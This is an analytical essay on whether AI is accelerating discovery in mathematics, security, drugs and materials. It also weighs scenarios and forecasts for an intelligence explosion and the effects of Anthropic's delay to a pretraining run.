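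Some of the recent burst may come from applying existing abilities to a large backlog of open problems. Soon after the unit distance result, four mathematicians drew on it to disprove the sum-product conjecture, a famous claim about sets of numbers. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) later showed that a model available to the public before their proof could have disproved the conjecture unaided. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the central approach of the unit distance disproof without internet access, although the people who ran it already knew the unit distance conjecture was false.

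Suppose a new model can solve a backlog of 500 problems that people have neglected, and it solves them all in two months. That is a rate of 3,000 a year, but the rate then falls to zero until a better model arrives. A technology explosion requires a sustained increase, and seven months is too short to tell that apart from a backlog being cleared.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year.

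### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

Cryptography is close to pure mathematics, but its results can have immediate practical effects. An RSA key, which protects messages and digital signatures, contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find those primes can break the key. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one bypasses older protections on signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Security standards had long advised against keys of this length, so the main danger is to old systems that nobody has updated.

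The public may not hear about more serious discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses, which they believe pose no immediate threat to the public (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, December 2026). A count of published results would therefore understate progress in this field.

AI is also finding flaws in ordinary software. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*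 (December 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

Finding flaws faster can make people less safe if fixes don't speed up too. Suppose website owners take 60 days to install a fix, and attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published flaw into a working attack. Each site was exposed for the remaining 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure almost doubles, to 59 days. In the long run, AI audits could make software safer by finding flaws before attackers do, if developers can repair flaws faster than they introduce new ones.

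Lean shows that defenders can sometimes keep up. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs. Developers responded within months by writing more checkers, including one that Breitner created and proved correct just before it was needed for the Riemann proof. But they had to repair only a few small programs, and didn't have to persuade the owners of millions of websites to install anything.

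### Drugs and materials

AI can shorten the early stages of drug development, as it did for rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to selecting a drug candidate, which often takes several years.

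The clinical trials took longer. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before the trial, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

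The project took about six years from the search for a target to the published trial. If AI had done its 18 months of work in a day, the project would still have taken about four and a half years, and the drug would still have needed a larger trial.

AI might also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to succeed. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is a much better record than usual. Four of ten had passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That is about average for the industry, though the sample is too small to rule out a large improvement or a decline.

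In materials science, automated laboratories can run experiments quickly, but their results need careful checking. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. It had often misidentified known compounds as new.

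More recently, researchers have sped up measurement. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) kept chemicals flowing through their equipment and measured them continuously instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. Their method collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. Faster measurement could remove a bottleneck in the search for materials, but manufacturers would still have to test any new material and learn to produce it in bulk.

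*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely cited paper by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents when they used AI. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the figures are not reliable evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

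### Why productivity figures show so little

A century of progress in a decade would mean technology improving by about 12.5% a year, which would eventually be obvious in economic statistics. No such growth had appeared by late 2025. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but that figure projects a three-month change over a full year. Compared with a year earlier, output per hour was up just 1.9%, close to the long-run average.

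Using AI at work is unlikely to have made a large difference yet. The FRED Blog's survey figures imply that it would have added only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, even if workers had turned all the extra time AI saved them into output.

Output per hour is also a poor measure of technology. It rises when a company buys more computers for each worker, even if the computers are no better. Total factor productivity is meant to correct for this, but it is hard to estimate and governments revise it often. Reorganising a business around AI can lower measured productivity at first, because staff spend time on changes that don't yet produce anything to sell.

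Both measures also miss much of science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no price, and a promising drug may earn nothing until it passes its trials. Productivity figures could therefore stay normal during the first years of a technology explosion. Normal figures are better evidence that new technology hasn't yet transformed the economy than that discovery hasn't sped up.

### What a good index would count

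A better index would apply the method of *FrontierMath Erdős* to many fields. Researchers would list important problems in advance, record every attempt, and publish the cost and the amount of human help. They would also need to know how quickly people solved such problems before AI, information that both mathematics tests lack.

The index would have to give more weight to more important problems. Suppose mathematicians used to solve 20 typical problems a year from a list and now solve 100, but 90 of the 100 are each worth only a tenth as much. The weighted total is then 10 + 9 = 19, slightly less than before, even though the number of solved problems has risen fivefold. In applied fields, the index should also record when a discovery passes its trials and when people start to use it, because faster drug design doesn't necessarily mean that patients get new treatments sooner.

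Without such an index, the evidence suggests that mathematics and parts of computer security are advancing rapidly, but not yet that many fields are. This fits the prediction that progress will speed up first where researchers can do most of the work by reasoning. Slow trials also held back rentosertib, which is consistent with the weak-link argument.

But reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because mathematics, cryptography and software also let AI check its answers quickly and cheaply, the advantage that Patel saw in AI research. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding takes no laboratory, but a program can't check whether the guests will get along. If quick checking matters most, AI may advance more slowly in law or history than in mathematics, even though none of these fields depends on experiments.

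It is hard to check whether a model chooses good questions, even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right statement much harder than proving it. Their benchmark supplies all the statements, so a model could solve every problem on it and still be poor at discovering the right statements to prove.

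## Which scenario would come first, and what forecasts assume

The three explosions can trigger one another. If AI improves itself, its owner can run many copies of the better model, and those copies can work on medicine or materials. The money these copies earn can pay for chips to train better models, and new technology can make those chips cheaper.

The three explosions can also slow one another, mostly because they compete for the same chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for research on more capable AI and 19% for serving customers. If it cut the research share to 19% and raised the customer share to 51%, it could serve customers about 2.7 times as much AI, but would have less than a third as much compute for improving its models.

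### Four possible sequences

| Sequence | What outsiders would see first | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement first, everything else later | One company's models pull far ahead, while daily life hardly changes | That company, or its government |
| Wide spread with little self-improvement | People delegate far more work to AI, but the best models improve at the usual pace | Owners of data centres, then countries with large industries |
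| Faster science from many ordinary AI researchers | Discoveries speed up in several fields, but AI itself doesn't | Many actors, especially those with laboratories and equipment |
| A burst of self-improvement that stalls for lack of chips | AI's abilities jump, then progress slows and chip orders rise | One company, then the chip supply chain |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can study their own staff and generate the training data. Chip research is harder to automate because it needs physical experiments and specialised knowledge that researchers outside the AI companies pass on through apprenticeships. Automating chip factories also requires good robots.

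In Forethought's "rapid" scenario, better software raises effective compute at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI then finds quicker ways to make chips and build factories, so growth in hardware keeps progress from slowing. Most AI chips and leading developers are in the United States, so one country or even one company could end up with most of the power.

The size of that company's advantage would depend on the speed of progress. A six-month lead would amount to one doubling if AI's ability doubles every six months, but to six doublings, or a 64-fold advantage, if it doubles every month. No company seems to have secured such a lead yet. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Google DeepMind's public models looked far behind its rivals' in the spring but were competitive again by November.

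Forethought's "bumpy" scenario starts the same way, but the software burst slows after about a thousandfold gain. That gain is ten doublings, or ten months at one doubling a month. If further growth came only from chips, at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, the next thousandfold gain would take seven and a half years. Rivals would have time to catch up, and the companies that make chips and chip-making machines, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would gain influence.

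During the first thousandfold gain, the rapid and bumpy scenarios would be hard to tell apart. Signs of acceleration in 2026 are therefore poor evidence about who would eventually hold power.

In the "gradual" scenario, progress doesn't accelerate until AI and robots also take over chip production. It starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, but effective compute eventually doubles within months. In the early years, AI would spread widely with little self-improvement, as companies built more data centres and ran more copies of their models. Data centre owners would have a large advantage during this period, especially if customers had few models to choose from. Power would later spread to countries that can expand mining, energy and construction quickly. Forethought names China and the Gulf states, and thinks this could favour authoritarian countries over democracies.

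Faster science from ordinary AI researchers doesn't match any of Forethought's three scenarios. Its effect on power would depend on what they studied. Better drugs would mostly benefit patients and the organisations able to test and make them. Better chips would allow better models and more copies of them, and could start an intelligence explosion that depended on the chip supply chain.

Forethought observes that there has been little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios. This gap is serious because plans to restrain one leading company would do little to limit power that comes from factories in many countries.

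### The forecasts of November 2026

The best-known recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** this AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can do all white-collar work.

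On 10 November, all the authors predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

These are forecasts of an intelligence explosion. They don't predict how quickly hospitals would adopt the AI or how soon robots would build factories.

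METR's report on Anthropic did most to change the authors' minds. They calculated from it that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of AI reaching that speed by November. AI also reached that speed five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

On most other measures, AI was behind that scenario. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Either AI became useful for research at a lower level of ability than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high.

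The November update used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent faster pace continues but doesn't accelerate |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and the speed-up grows exponentially |
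| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | The trend continues without a further boost from AI |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps bringing a larger boost than the last |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | The group's model of the feedback loop is right |

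Three of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, yet two of those three still give a date of 2027. The forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore doesn't depend on a runaway feedback loop. However, the methods are not independent, because several use data from Anthropic.

The February date is the least convincing. It comes from a model in which the present speed-up was very unlikely, and the authors couldn't settle on an explanation for the error. The forecast moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in simulations that match both months than in most of those that match only November.

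Tadepalli accepts that METR found evidence about automating AI research, but doubts that this evidence extends to superintelligence. AI might need data from many other fields to outperform experts in them, and faster AI research wouldn't necessarily supply those data. This is a good reason to treat the 2028 odds as much less certain than the forecast for AI research.

He also thinks Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments faster than usual, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. In a model he cites, doubling the usual growth in that compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments.

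Staff reports may exaggerate AI's help too. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of them before giving up its best models. The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of headcount to use the best AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But this understates AI's total contribution, because it measures the gain over an older model that was already useful.

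The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts often. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, they moved their dates much earlier.

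The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in Defense One's *‘I was seriously wrong’*. This forecast, too, is about how capable AI becomes, not how widely it spreads. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

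Recent experience is a reason to take forecasts of rapid AI progress seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Forecasters with strong records on geopolitical events had predicted much slower progress than occurred. AI experts had also predicted progress that was too slow, while AI company leaders had predicted progress that was slightly too fast. But people were still doing much of the AI research during those months.

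### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports forecasts of much slower progress. In autumn 2023, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding date for every *occupation* was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The dates also depended on the form of the question. For the task milestone, respondents who estimated the chance for each of several years gave dates about twice as far away as those who named a year for each of several chances.

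The survey's question about "explosive progress" concerned global technology, so the answers are forecasts of a technology explosion. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Many respondents therefore expected a technology explosion eventually, but not within the first two years.

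These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve famous mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, and AI had helped to solve two of those by November 2026. The survey's starting point is also much later than that of the AI Futures Project, because its milestone includes every kind of physical work, while a Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good only at AI research.

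### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

Forecasting models also affect which policies look worthwhile. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted better security and better alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend).

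Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Researchers can still use existing models and apply what they learn to the January training run.

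If the delayed model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would lose about two and a half days of research progress. But if important discoveries required the large training run itself, the delay could set research back almost the full six weeks. The estimate of two to three days therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from smaller experiments.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The effects look larger in the AI Futures Project's model:

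| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days after each model | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| Wait 60–90 days after each model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

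*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for waiting periods, but it uses the same model, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A waiting period matters more than a single late training run because it applies to every new model, including those that arrive when progress is fastest. Binder's formula for construction delays, g = κ e^(−gτ), gives the effect of a waiting period τ if the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. A 60-day wait would lengthen the doubling time of AI's ability from one year to about 13 months, or from one month to about two months.

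The compute limit has the largest effect because it slows research directly.

Amodei still calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead over competitors through a delay that barely changes when the first dangerous AI arrives.

All these estimates assume that the main danger comes from an intelligence explosion. Delaying the next model does not stop companies from running more copies of existing ones, and could even free chips to do so. The AI Futures Project's broader proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040 and also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).
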